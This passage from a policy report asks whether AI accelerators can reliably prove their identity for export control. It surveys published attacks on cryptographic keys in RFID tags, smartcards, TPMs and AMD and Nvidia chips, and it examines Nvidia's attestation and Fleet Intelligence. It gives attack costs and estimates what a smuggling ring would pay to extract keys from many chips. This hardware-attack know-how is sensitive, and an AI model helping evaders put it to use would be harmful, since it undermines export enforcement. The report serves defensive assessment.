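| US passport card | No key | One read, from up to 50 metres | A reader and a tag costing under ten cents | A copy of the readable data, without the matching face |
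| DST | 40 bits | A quarter of a second, a few inches away | Under $3,500 for a search within an hour | Petrol, or a car with its immobiliser defeated |
| MIFARE Classic | 48 bits | One or two exchanges with a reader | About €40 and an ordinary computer | A cloned or restored card |
| FM11RF08S | 48 bits | A few minutes with the card | A general-purpose RFID research tool | All the keys on the card |

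(Relaying a contactless card's answers avoids the key altogether and needs a different defence, based on timing.)

### Keys that were weak from the start

A sound signature scheme still fails if the maker generates keys in a way that lets an attacker work them out. The largest known case involved Infineon, a German chipmaker whose security chips go into smartcards, TPMs and other companies' products.

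Infineon's chips could generate keys for RSA, a widely used signature scheme. An RSA private key depends on two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and the public key contains their product *N* = *pq*. Anyone who can split *N* back into *p* and *q* has the private key. This is impractical when the primes are large and random, but a smartcard's small processor takes a long time to find such primes. As Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, explains, manufacturers looked for ways to speed up the search. Infineon's library only considered numbers of the form

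*p* = *kM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*),

where *M* is a fixed product of many small primes, and only *k* and *a* vary. No number of this form is divisible by any of the small primes in *M*, so the chip wastes less time on candidates that cannot be prime. Unfortunately there are far fewer such numbers than there are primes of the same size, and their regular structure makes *N* much easier to split.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, found the flaw by studying large numbers of keys exported from smartcards, without having to take the chips apart. An attacker needs only the public key and can quickly tell whether it is weak. Renting the computing power to break a key would cost at most $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The flaw had been in chips certified under American and international security standards since at least 2012. The team confirmed about 760,000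 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Some of the keys belonged to TPMs, and computer makers including HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had to issue updates.

Whether a smuggling ring would use such a flaw could depend on whether breaking a key costs $76 or $40,000. Each chip has its own key, so the ring would pay again for every chip. At $40,000 a key, which is comparable to the price of a high-end accelerator, breaking the keys might double the cost of the shipment, while $76 a key would hardly matter. The ring would not need a laboratory at either price, and chip 4711 sends its public key to anyone who asks for an attestation. A flaw of this kind in the keys that sign certificates would be much worse, because a ring could break one key for $40,000 and then certify as many imaginary chips as it liked.

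Estonia had put Infineon chips in its identity cards, which citizens use to sign contracts and vote online. The researchers alerted the authorities on 30 August 2017. *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (Schneier, 2017) quotes the authorities' estimate that the flaw affected almost 750,000 cards. As a precaution, the authorities restricted access to the database of public keys, which anyone can safely read in a sound system. In early November the government suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017).

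Officials had said there was no evidence of misuse and that the cost ruled out large-scale vote fraud. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange disagreed on their blog, cr.yp.to (2017). A paper from August 2016 had already shown that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random, and Bernstein and Lange's "best guess" was that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier and quietly used it. They cited no actual attack, but breaking a key from public data leaves no trace on the card, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody had done it.

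Estonia's cards had other problems too. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, examined the certificates in the public repository and found that the manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip, contrary to the security requirements. In several cases, different people's cards contained the same private key, so the cardholders could impersonate each other. A separate manufacturing fault corrupted some public keys, which in one case made it possible to recover the private key. Some of Taiwan's citizen cards had a defective random number generator, a fault that Nemec and colleagues distinguish from the Infineon flaw.

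Outsiders found the Infineon and Estonian faults because they had many public keys to compare. A government that requires AI chips to prove their identity could ask the maker for the public key of every chip it sells, and have independent cryptographers check the keys for duplicates and patterns. This would cost little and reveal no secrets, but it would not catch every fault. For example, if an insider has arranged for the factory to calculate all its "random" keys from one number that the insider knows, the keys can pass every statistical test.

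### Keys that somebody else already has

A good key offers no protection if somebody copies it before the device reaches its user. In February 2015 The Intercept, a news site, reported that British and American intelligence agencies had hacked into the network of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and stolen encryption keys. The report, which Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ* (2015) quotes, relied on a secret British document from 2010 that Edward Snowden had leaked. With the keys, the agencies could listen to mobile calls without the operator's help and decrypt calls they had intercepted earlier, according to a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group.

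Gemalto (2015) published its findings six days after the story. It agreed that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened" and linked it to two sophisticated intrusions it had detected in 2010. But it maintained that the attackers had reached only its office network, which held no SIM keys, and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It argued that the leaked document described attempts to intercept keys on their way from SIM suppliers to phone operators. Gemalto normally sent these keys through a secure system. It counted only 38 key exchanges from SIM suppliers among the 1,719 listed in the document. It also said that the 300,000 keys reportedly taken from a Somali operator could not have been Gemalto's, because it had never sold that operator any cards.

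Gemalto had an interest in playing the theft down, and since it had failed to identify the intruders in 2010, it could hardly be certain in 2015 of everything they had done. But in both accounts, the agencies wanted the lists of keys that the factory sends to operators. The factory has to send these lists because each SIM shares a secret key with its operator, and stealing a list is easier than attacking the cards one at a time.

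With digital signatures, there is no such list to steal. A thief would have to copy each private key, or the secret used to generate it, at the factory as it is put into the chip. At 64 bytes each, the secrets of a million chips would take up 64 megabytes and could be carried out on a memory stick.

Some operators of access cards make the theft easier still by putting the same key in every card and reader. Sharing a key lets an offline reader check any card without looking up that card's key. Radboud University, where Garcia's team worked, warned that shared keys made the MIFARE flaw especially serious in building passes. An attacker who recovers the key from one reader can make working copies of cards for the whole building. The team demonstrated an attack on the university's own doors. An AI-chip maker that used one identity key for an entire model would take the same risk with every chip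 of that model, wherever it was.

### What carries over to AI chips

The weak ciphers were mostly a way to save money. A MIFARE Classic chip cost half a euro in small quantities in 2008, and Nohl and colleagues noted that tags with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much. The MIFARE chip's secret cipher took about 400 logic gates, while the smallest known circuit for AES, a public standard, took 3,400. An AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors and can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so its maker has no reason to economise on a few thousand gates. Current accelerators use published signature schemes, and Nvidia gives each of its recent data-centre GPUs its own key and certificate. Nobody will find a chip's key by trying every possibility, as Bono's team did.

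A published scheme can still fail, and a failure affects every chip at once, however well the maker protected the individual keys. An assessor should ask whether the chip can switch to another scheme and whether the official could trust the switch. A new key certified only by the old one cannot be trusted once attackers can forge the old key's signatures.

The other failures could recur, and how likely they are depends on how the factory gives each chip its secret. In the two main methods, either a secure machine generates the secret and writes it into the chip, or the chip generates its own. The first method lets the maker use a carefully tested source of randomness, but the secret briefly exists outside the chip, and the maker has to be trusted not to keep a copy. Parsovs found one private key in several people's cards, which shows how this can go wrong. The second method keeps the secret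 inside the chip but relies on the chip's own generator, and Infineon's chips generated their weak keys this way. Elliptic-curve keys, which many server chips use, do not have the Infineon flaw, but they are no safer if the random numbers used to make them are predictable.

One modern design is Caliptra, an open root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022 for chipmakers to build into processors and accelerators. At the factory, each chip receives a different random secret in its fuses, which are circuit elements that the maker can set only once. The fuses hold the secret in encrypted form, and the key to decrypt it comes from elsewhere in the chip's circuitry. Each time the chip starts, Caliptra decrypts the secret and calculates a pair of signature keys from it. Software running on the chip can ask for signatures but cannot read the private key.

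The factory then has to endorse the key. The chip sends a signed request containing its public key and receives a certificate in return. The official in Washington will rely on this certificate for years, so the maker has to be sure that the request came from a real chip on its production line and not from a program on a technician's laptop. The maker can establish this only through the factory's procedures, because a program with its own key can also sign a request.

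Caliptra's designers also considered theft at the factory. After delivery, the owner can add a second random secret to another set of fuses. The chip combines it with the first to calculate a second pair of keys, which someone who copied only the factory secret cannot calculate. This suits a cloud company that trusts itself more than its suppliers, but in export control the owner is the suspect. A dishonest owner who chose the second secret needs only the stolen factory secret to have both. The first key also certifies the second, so anyone with the factory secret can certify a second key of their own. The official would notice only if they had recorded the genuine second key earlier, when there was still reason to trust it.

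Because Caliptra's design is open, outsiders can look for the equivalent of Fudan's undocumented command. That is an improvement on a data sheet, but it covers only the published part. The chipmaker still connects Caliptra to its own fuses, random number generator and debugging circuits, and the finished chip may differ from the published design. Complex chips also need special access for factory testing, and an assessor should find out how the maker turns that access off before sale and whether one password can turn it back on in every chip.

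If the maker logs every certificate it issues, an auditor can compare the total with the number of chips that passed their final tests and look for certificates that match no chip. This audit would not detect a copied secret, because the thief uses the genuine chip's certificate. To reduce that risk, the maker can have the machine that writes the secrets erase its copy of each one immediately, and require two people to be present whenever anyone changes the machine's software. The official cannot check from Washington whether the factory followed either rule when it made a particular chip.

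## Judging how hard a key is to extract from smartcards and TPMs

Even if chip 4711 has a sound signature scheme and a random key that nobody copied at the factory, its owner in Kuala Lumpur can still try to extract the key. Researchers and pirates have attacked smartcards this way since the 1990s and TPMs since at least 2010, and some have published what it took. The effort ranges from months of work with an ion-beam machine to running a program on the target. For a smuggling ring with thousands of chips, the difficulty of extracting each further key matters more than the difficulty of extracting the first.

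### How a key gets out of a chip

The most direct way to extract a key is to open the chip. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) describes how an attacker can remove the packaging and read the signals on the chip's internal wires through very fine needles. This takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory and destroys the packaging. The attacker needs little advance knowledge of the chip, and similar techniques work on many products. Encrypting the chip's memory gives only limited protection, because the processor must decrypt the data before using it.

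Attackers can also try to extract a key by measuring a working chip from outside, which is called a side-channel attack. The chip's power consumption, radio emissions and computing time all vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. If those numbers include the key, enough measurements may reveal it.

The third method is to disturb the chip so that it makes a mistake. A very short drop in the supply voltage, known as a glitch, can make a processor skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. A good target is the check that the firmware carries the maker's signature. If a glitch defeats that check, the chip will run the attacker's program, which may then read out the key.

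Kömmerling and Kuhn also included attacks that exploit ordinary software flaws through the chip's normal connections. Like measuring and disturbing the chip, these attacks leave it intact.

Attackers often combine the methods. In the market for pirate television cards, Kömmerling and Kuhn repeatedly saw pirates open a few cards to learn how they worked, then use that knowledge to design a cheaper attack that left the card intact. Once the pirates had prepared the attack for one type of card, they could usually repeat it on another card of that type within seconds. Later breaks may therefore cost much less than the first.

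### Early smartcards and the first broken TPM

In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn reported an attack on a security processor made by Dallas Semiconductor for payment terminals and pay-television systems. A European signals security agency had described the series as the most secure on general sale. The processor had a connection that let an alarm erase the key, and one version had a metal layer to stop probing. But the processor encrypted its program one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so Kuhn could learn how the encryption worked by trial and error. He could then make the processor output its memory without opening the chip or finding the key. He developed the attack in a student laboratory in less than three months, using a personal computer and about $300 of parts.

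Opening a smartcard cost only a little more. In 1999 a new workstation for probing chips cost tens of thousands of dollars, but Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient attacker could assemble one from second-hand equipment for under $10,000. A focused ion beam machine, which can cut a chip's wires and deposit new ones, cost up to half a million dollars, but companies rented theirs out for a few hundred dollars an hour. Kömmerling and Kuhn knew of no really effective protection for smartcards against a carefully planned attack with such a machine. Larger security devices can erase their secrets when somebody opens them, but they need a battery to do so. A smartcard has no power outside the reader, so an attacker can disable its tamper detection before switching it on. An unplugged accelerator has the same weakness unless its maker has added a battery.

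Some cards had defences that their designers had undermined. A mesh of fine wires covered the chip to detect drilling, but breaking it only set a warning flag, which the card's software was supposed to notice and then erase the keys. An attacker who had already stopped the software from running normally could ignore the flag. In other cards, the manufacturer had blown a fuse to disconnect the factory's test circuits, but attackers reconnected them and used them to read the whole memory. An assessor needs to know what happens when each of a chip's sensors is triggered, as well as which sensors it has.

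Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a small security company, carried out the first well-known extraction from a TPM in 2010. He opened an Infineon chip used in TPMs and tapped its internal wiring, despite its wire mesh, light sensors and software traps. He told Redmond Magazine (*Black Hat*, 2010) that he could get at "all the keys and secrets". The work took six months by that account, or about nine according to Wilson's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (2010). He bought chips for pennies apiece to practise on. The project would have cost about $200,000 commercially, but once he had the technique he could open another chip and read its data in six or seven hours.

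Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, and that independent tests had found it too difficult to affect many users. One of its vice presidents told Robertson (2010, *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*) that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard, called the attack "exceedingly difficult to replicate in a real-world environment". Both were thinking of a thief with a stolen laptop, who would have to spend $200,000 to read one disk, whereas a smuggling ring could spread that cost over a thousand chips.

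### A certified TPM that leaked its key through timing

By 2019 attackers no longer needed to open some TPMs, or even touch them. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, in *TPM-FAIL*, measured how long several models took to sign messages with elliptic-curve keys. The standard scheme uses the private key *d* and a new secret random number *k* for each signature. If *h* is the hash of the message, the signature consists of a number *r*, which the chip calculates from *k*, and

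*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *n* is public. Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows *h*, *r* and *s*. If they also learn *k*, they can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *n*.

So the chip has to protect every *k* as carefully as the key itself. Intel's TPM, which runs as firmware inside the company's chipsets, appeared to process *k* four bits at a time and skip any zeros at the start. It therefore finished slightly sooner when *k* began with four zeros, which happens about once in 16 signatures. Each fast signature reveals only about four of the 256 bits of *k*, but a known mathematical method can combine the leaked bits, and 78 fast signatures were usually enough to find *d*. Collecting them took about 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures, or four minutes with full control of the computer. The team also recovered a key over a local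 network in about five hours by repeatedly connecting to a server that used the TPM to identify itself.

Researchers extracted the key from a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics after about 40,000 signatures, which took 80 minutes. The chip had a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL4+, on a scale of thoroughness from 1 to 7, and the requirements for TPMs explicitly included resistance to timing attacks. Intel issued a firmware update and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected chip, but neither fix could protect an owner whose key had already been copied.

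An official who checks a chip once a day would need more than three years to collect 1,248 signatures. The chip's owner may be able to request thousands in an hour, since software running on the chip can often request signatures. A maker could reserve the identity key for occasional checks and limit how often it signs. That would slow down any attack that depends on many signatures, with little inconvenience to an honest owner.

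### Glitches in AMD's processors

AMD's Epyc server processors contain a security processor that serves as their root of trust. AMD designed it to protect cloud customers' data even from a malicious data centre administrator, who is in much the same position as the owner of an AI chip. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Krachenfels and two colleagues describe how they defeated the security processor with a $30 microcontroller and a $12 device for rewriting flash memory. They briefly lowered the voltage to make it accept their own firmware, then extracted the keys it uses to sign attestations. The method worked on all three generations of Epyc then on sale. As proof, they published their paper's title signed with the extracted keys, and anyone could check the signatures against public keys on AMD's servers.

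Anyone with such a key can forge attestations without further physical access to the processor. AMD had prepared for a leaked key in its newest scheme. That scheme calculates the signing key from a permanent secret seed in the chip and the firmware's version numbers, so installing an update produces a new key and a verifier can then reject the old one. But the team could extract the seed and use it to calculate a valid key for any firmware version. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to comment officially on the attack.

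*faulTPM* (2023) extended the glitch to the TPM firmware in AMD's laptop and desktop processors and confirmed the attack on three systems. The equipment cost about $195, including $120 for test probes. An attacker needed two or three hours with the computer to extract a secret unique to the processor, which unlocked everything the TPM had stored, including any identity keys. After that, the attacker could read the TPM's contents again just by copying a memory chip on the motherboard.

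AMD had put this secret in a part of the processor that firmware was not supposed to be able to read. In the older of the two generations tested, an oversight let the researchers work out the secret one byte at a time. AMD had fixed this in the newer generation, but firmware could still make the hardware do the next calculation with the secret and then read the result. That result was just as useful, because the TPM calculated all its storage keys from it. An assessor should therefore trace everything a chip calculates from its secret and check which results firmware can read.

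### Fourteen years of successful evaluations

In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab showed that the best-certified chips could also leak. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, attacked the YubiKey 5, a small device that plugs into a computer to prove the user's identity at login and contains an Infineon security chip. A probe held close to the chip recorded its radio emissions for a few minutes, and about 24 hours of calculation then produced the private key, which an attacker could use to make a working clone. Roche thought more engineering could cut the calculation to less than an hour. The equipment was worth €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*.

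The leak came from the signature equation, where the time taken to calculate *k*⁻¹ depended on the secret number. Moghimi and colleagues had noticed in 2019 that an Infineon TPM's signing times varied, but had found no way to exploit it. Roche's probe could follow individual steps inside the calculation. The fault was in Infineon's cryptographic library, which the company also used in its TPMs, and NinjaLab found that it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. According to a passage from the paper that a reader posted at Schneier on Security's *yubikey side channel attack* (2024), the TPMs had passed at level 4 for resistance to attack and the other chips at level 5, the highest.

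A certificate at that level is still useful because it means a skilled laboratory spent a long time looking for weaknesses. But outsiders can keep looking for years after the evaluation ends. Certification can also delay fixes. When Roche published, Infineon had already written a corrected library, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the library had not yet passed evaluation.

Roche did most of the research on a smartcard that had a similar Infineon chip and let buyers install their own programs. He used it to learn how the library worked before turning to the YubiKey. If an AI chip shares its root of trust with a cheap consumer card, attackers can practise on the card in the same way. Repeating a published attack is easier than developing one. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group reproduced Roche's attack in two weeks with equipment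 built in its own laboratory.

NinjaLab advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, since even a vulnerable one protects them from fake login pages. That advice is sensible when the attacker is a distant fraudster who would have to steal the device first, but it doesn't apply to an AI chip if the attacker is its owner, who already has it.

### New attacks in 2026

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret seed from AMD's Epyc processors using software alone. The attack was on the Milan generation, one of the three that Buhren and Krachenfels had glitched. One flaw let the researchers run their own code on the security processor, and another let them read the fuses that hold the seed. An update may fix such flaws, but it can't change a seed that an attacker already has. In 2021 an attacker had to connect wires to each motherboard, whereas an operator with many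 vulnerable servers could now in principle run the same program on all of them.

Another attack worked without extracting the TPM's keys. Many computers have a discrete TPM, a separate chip connected to the main processor by wires on the motherboard. *Not Discrete Enough* (2026) reports an attack that broke the disk encryption of a modern laptop and a workstation within minutes. It reset the TPM and replayed the measurements of a normal startup, and the TPM released the disk key. If an attestation depends on measurements sent over exposed wires, the same weakness could lead a genuine TPM to sign a false statement about a computer's firmware.

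The researchers recommend that existing computers also require a PIN, and that new designs put the TPM inside the main processor, where nobody can reach the wires. A PIN doesn't help when the attacker is the owner, who knows it. Moving the TPM inside the processor stops attacks on the wires, but $195 of equipment was still enough to break AMD's firmware TPM, which was inside the processor.

The table lists the cases in which attackers extracted keys or other secrets.

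| Year | Target | Access | Equipment | Time | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Dallas security processor | The chip, unopened | About $300 of parts and a PC | Under three months to develop | The processor's secret program and data |
| 1999 | Smartcards in general | The card, opened | From under $10,000, second-hand | Hours or weeks | The card's memory, including keys |
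| 2010 | Infineon TPM chip | The chip, opened | Ion-beam machine; project worth about $200,000 | Six to nine months, then six or seven hours a chip | All keys on the chip |
| 2019 | Intel firmware TPM | Software on the computer, or a network connection | An ordinary computer | Four minutes, or about five hours by network | A signing key |
| 2019 | STMicroelectronics TPM, certified at EAL4+ | Full control of the computer | An ordinary computer | 80 minutes | A signing key |
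| 2021 | AMD Epyc processors | The motherboard | About $42 | Automatic after initial tuning | Attestation keys for any firmware version |
| 2023 | AMD firmware TPM | The motherboard | About $195 | Two or three hours | Everything stored in the TPM |
| 2024 | Infineon chip in YubiKey, certified at the highest resistance level | A few minutes next to the chip | About €11,000 | About 24 hours of calculation | A signing key, and so a clone |
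| 2026 | AMD Epyc Milan processor | Software only | No special equipment | A program run on the target | The seed for all its attestation keys |

The equipment figures leave out the researchers' labor, which was usually the largest cost of the first attack. The cases are also a biased sample, because researchers who fail to break a chip rarely publish. The cases show that extraction is often possible, but not how often a determined attempt fails.

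### What chips did for bank cards

Despite these attacks, smartcard chips have served their main purpose well in bank cards, the largest test of the technology.

A card's magnetic stripe holds fixed data, which a thief can copy onto a blank card with a cheap reader. The chip uses challenge and response instead. British banks introduced chips and PINs in the mid-2000s. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, losses from counterfeit cards fell from a peak of about £170 million in 2008 to about £13 million in 2019. American shops adopted chips later, and Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had switched fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019.

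British losses peaked after the change because the new cards still had magnetic stripes. Criminals copied the stripes and used the copies in countries where shops and cash machines did not check the chip. They also turned to online and telephone purchases, which require only the details printed on the card. Britain's losses from such purchases rose from about £330 million in 2008 to about £470 million in 2019, though they would probably have risen anyway as people shopped more online.

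A good laboratory could probably have extracted the keys from some of these cards, but it would rarely have been worth the effort. Each card has its own keys, and Kömmerling and Kuhn noted in 1999 that a bank can easily revoke them.

The fraud figures are good evidence that chips stop cheap copying by strangers, but weak evidence that they stop an owner with a laboratory, who will not report a stolen key. The figures also suggest that if extraction became too expensive, smugglers could look for countries, companies or older accelerators that a checking scheme does not cover, just as card thieves looked for shops that did not check the chip.

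### A games console built to resist its owner

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, which it released in November 2013, on the assumption that its owner would attack it. Some owners of earlier consoles had modified them to play games without paying. Tony Chen, who worked on the console's security, explained the design in a 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. The designers trusted only the main processor chip, and assumed that an owner could read or change anything on the memory chips, the disk and the wires between them. They aimed to make an attack cost more than about ten games, or roughly $600 per console, so that few owners would find piracy worthwhile, rather than to make an attack impossible.

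For more than ten years, nobody published a way to play pirated games on the Xbox One. In 2024 a hobbyist released software that took control of one part of the system, but it did not defeat the protection on games. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a voltage glitch that took over the original 2013 model as it started up. The glitch attacks code that Microsoft built permanently into the processor, so an update cannot fix it.

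A mass-produced processor can evidently withstand attacks by its owner for twelve years, which is longer than most accelerators are likely to stay in commercial use. But attackers had less to gain from the console. Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a special developer mode, so hobbyists had one less reason to attack it. Pirates could save a few hundred dollars per console, whereas a smuggled accelerator may be worth $40,000. A smuggling ring willing to spend a tenth of that to keep the chip hidden would have $4,000 per chip, nearly seven times the attack cost that Microsoft's designers were aiming for.

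### From one chip to a thousand

A skilled laboratory that has the device and enough time can usually extract the key. Anderson and Kuhn had reached this view by 1996, and an official at a military agency who read their draft agreed that the most a designer can do is "impose cost and delay". Whether an attacker can copy identities in bulk depends on how much it costs to extract the key from each additional chip, unless a single break exposes the keys of all the chips.

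Suppose a ring wants to extract a different key from each of 1,000 accelerators, and the attacks on earlier devices would work on them at the same cost. With Tarnovsky's method, developing the attack costs $200,000 and each chip takes up to seven hours on an ion-beam machine. At $300 an hour, within the range that Kömmerling and Kuhn gave in 1999, seven hours cost $2,100. The total for all the chips is $2.3 million, or $2,300 each, about 6% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator. One machine would have to run continuously for almost ten months.

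A glitch attack like the one in faulTPM takes up to three hours per chip. Ten sets of equipment would cost about $2,000 and could finish the job in under two weeks if they ran day and night. A software attack would need no equipment and could run on every machine at once. All three attacks work even when every chip has its own key, but the first is a serious industrial project, while the software attack takes little more work than installing a program.

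These estimates may make extraction look easier than it would be on an AI chip. Most smartcards still use a 40-nanometre manufacturing process, according to Roche, while the latest accelerators have much finer circuits, which are harder to probe. A ring also needs its accelerators to keep working, and opening them could break them. However, attacks that use glitches, measurements or software flaws do not require opening the accelerator, and most of the attacks published since 2019 have used these methods.

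A maker's claim that nobody can open its chip is not enough to show that the key is safe. The maker should also be able to say what happens if an attacker gets the security processor to run the wrong code. If the hardware lets firmware use the key but never read it, or anything from which it could be calculated, the attacker can make the chip sign false statements but needs the chip for every signature. If firmware can read the key, one successful glitch lets the attacker copy it and sign anywhere without the chip.

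## What today's AI accelerators promise against their owner

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already contain an identity key and can produce attestations. Nvidia designed these features, and chose which attacks to defend against, for companies that rent GPUs in somebody else's data centre and don't want the operator to see their data. An export-control official would instead use them to check on the owner, who is often also the operator.

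The feature is part of confidential computing, which several chipmakers offer. The renter's programs run and store their data in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the server whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator's software cannot read it. Before the renter sends anything secret to the GPU, software in the virtual machine requests an attestation from the GPU.

### One attestation from start to finish

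Nvidia has published only an outline of the process and keeps most of the firmware secret. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) filled in many of the gaps for the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. They combined patents and talks with experiments on the part of Nvidia's driver that anyone can read. Suppose chip 4711 is an H100.

At the factory, Nvidia burns a different identity key into each GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, code permanently built into the chip checks that the next piece of firmware is authentic. The chip then uses startup measurements to calculate a second pair of keys, the attestation keys, and certifies them with its identity key. It signs its reports with the private attestation key.

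The verifier requests the certificates and receives five. Two come from the GPU and cover the attestation key and the identity key. The other three come from Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, and lead up to Nvidia's root key. The verifier discards the root certificate it received and uses its own copy, in case an attacker has compromised the driver. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

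The GPU then sends its signed report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting, and identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier checks the signature, downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct values for those versions, and compares the hashes with the list. If any value doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

A verifier can also leave these checks to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which runs in the cloud and returns a signed result. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the result includes an overall pass or fail, the challenge number, and the certificates' status. An official who used the service would have to trust Nvidia's servers as well as the chip.

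How well the chip protects its identity key is harder to establish. Nvidia's patents indicate that only one small security processor in the GPU can access the key, and that this processor produces the attestation report. But in a 2023 talk, Nvidia's engineers said a different processor produces the report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, think the discrepancy doesn't affect security, because both processors are in the part of the GPU that everyone has to trust anyway.

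That is reasonable for a renter, but an assessor who suspects the owner needs to know whether firmware on the security processor can read the key or only use it. Outsiders cannot tell which is true of the H100, because the firmware is closed. Nvidia could say which without revealing any secret.

A chip can fail the check even if nobody has tampered with it. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia's diagnostic software can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel so that the GPU can stay in service. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and Nvidia warns that some older drivers then report a mismatch. In a scheme covering 100,000 Hopper GPUs, if one in a thousand had both the repair and an affected driver, 100 chips would fail without any tampering, and the check would still not catch a smuggler who had copied a key.

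### What Fleet Intelligence adds

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to use, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). It is mainly a maintenance tool. An agent, a small program on each server, sends readings such as temperature, power use and memory errors to Nvidia's cloud, where the owner can look for overheating or idle GPUs.

Attestation is an additional feature. Nvidia says the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to the Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or fail. The check runs once a day or on demand, and the result appears on the owner's dashboard.

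This is better than waiting for renters to ask, because somebody checks the chips regularly and the checks do not require confidential mode. Nvidia's *DEB Installation* specifies that Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs in ordinary mode. An owner who trains its own models has little reason to use confidential mode, since the owner would be hiding its data from itself.

The agent runs on the owner's machine, and an administrator can remove it with one command. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that owners can see what it collects, which also lets them easily modify it. An owner could not change the attestation measurements without invalidating their signature. But Nvidia mentions no signatures for the temperature and power readings, so officials should not treat those readings as proof that a chip is idle or busy.

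The owner's machine also decides whether a challenge reaches the chip. An owner who could choose the challenge number could record answers in advance, and Nvidia does not say in its description of Fleet Intelligence who chooses it. An official would also want to know what happens when a chip that used to answer every day stops answering. With a maintenance tool, the owner just sees a gap on the dashboard.

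The Remote Attestation Service could give investigators useful records. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service says that Nvidia collects each GPU's unique identity and users' internet addresses. An internet address is weak evidence of location, since an owner can route messages through another country, but a sudden change could still be a lead. However, Nvidia says it collects the data to run the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and will delete it when it is no longer needed for those purposes. Nvidia does not list export enforcement among them, so a government that wants to know where a chip connected from a year ago would have to arrange for Nvidia to keep the records.

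### The H100s and H200s already sold

Fleet Intelligence can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations, but not Hopper. Owners of H100s and H200s, the main Hopper models, can monitor their GPUs with the agent, but it gives them no signed proof of identity. If chip 4711 is an H100, the official receives only the agent's report that it is there, and a program on a machine without a GPU could send the same report.

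The H100 and H200 do have the necessary keys. Nvidia (2025) lists both among the GPUs that can run in confidential mode, along with the H800 and H20, which it designed for the Chinese market under earlier export rules. In that mode they can produce the attestation that Gu and colleagues traced. So the limit applies to what Fleet Intelligence can do with Hopper chips in ordinary mode. The installation guide doesn't explain why.

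| Generation | Examples | Attestation in confidential mode | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | No | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No, monitoring only |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes |

A government could require owners of Hopper chips to use confidential mode. The server would need a recent AMD or Intel processor with matching security features, and suitable firmware. On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine can have one GPU, or all eight in certain air-cooled servers. A change of mode takes effect only when the GPU resets, so switching to confidential mode just for a check would interrupt the owner's work. A cloud company with new servers could tolerate these burdens, but some honest owners would have to buy hardware to comply.

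The better option would be for Nvidia to extend ordinary-mode attestation to Hopper through a software or firmware update. Only Nvidia can say whether that is possible. Lawmakers should ask, because most of the advanced GPUs Nvidia sold in 2023 and 2024 were Hopper chips, so many of those that smugglers took to China in 2024 probably were too.

No update will help with the A100, which the United States has also restricted since 2022. Nvidia introduced the on-chip root of trust and attested startup with Hopper, the generation after the A100's. Earlier chips checked that their firmware was authentic but had no equivalent way to prove their state to a remote verifier, so officials would have to rely on audits and inspections.

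An owner can also refuse to install an update. A Hopper or Blackwell GPU already in Shenzhen works in ordinary mode without ever attesting to anyone. Officials can use Nvidia's attestation to learn something about the chips that do attest, but it has no effect on the others.

### The attacks that Nvidia excludes

Chipmakers publish threat models, which list the attacks a product should resist and those it need not. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper on confidential computing, lists "basic physical attacks" among those Nvidia's GPUs should resist and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those they need not. Its example of a basic attack is inserting a device into the connections between the GPU, the processor and the memory to read the traffic. Nvidia's GPUs encrypt what they send to the processor, so such a device would record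 only encrypted data.

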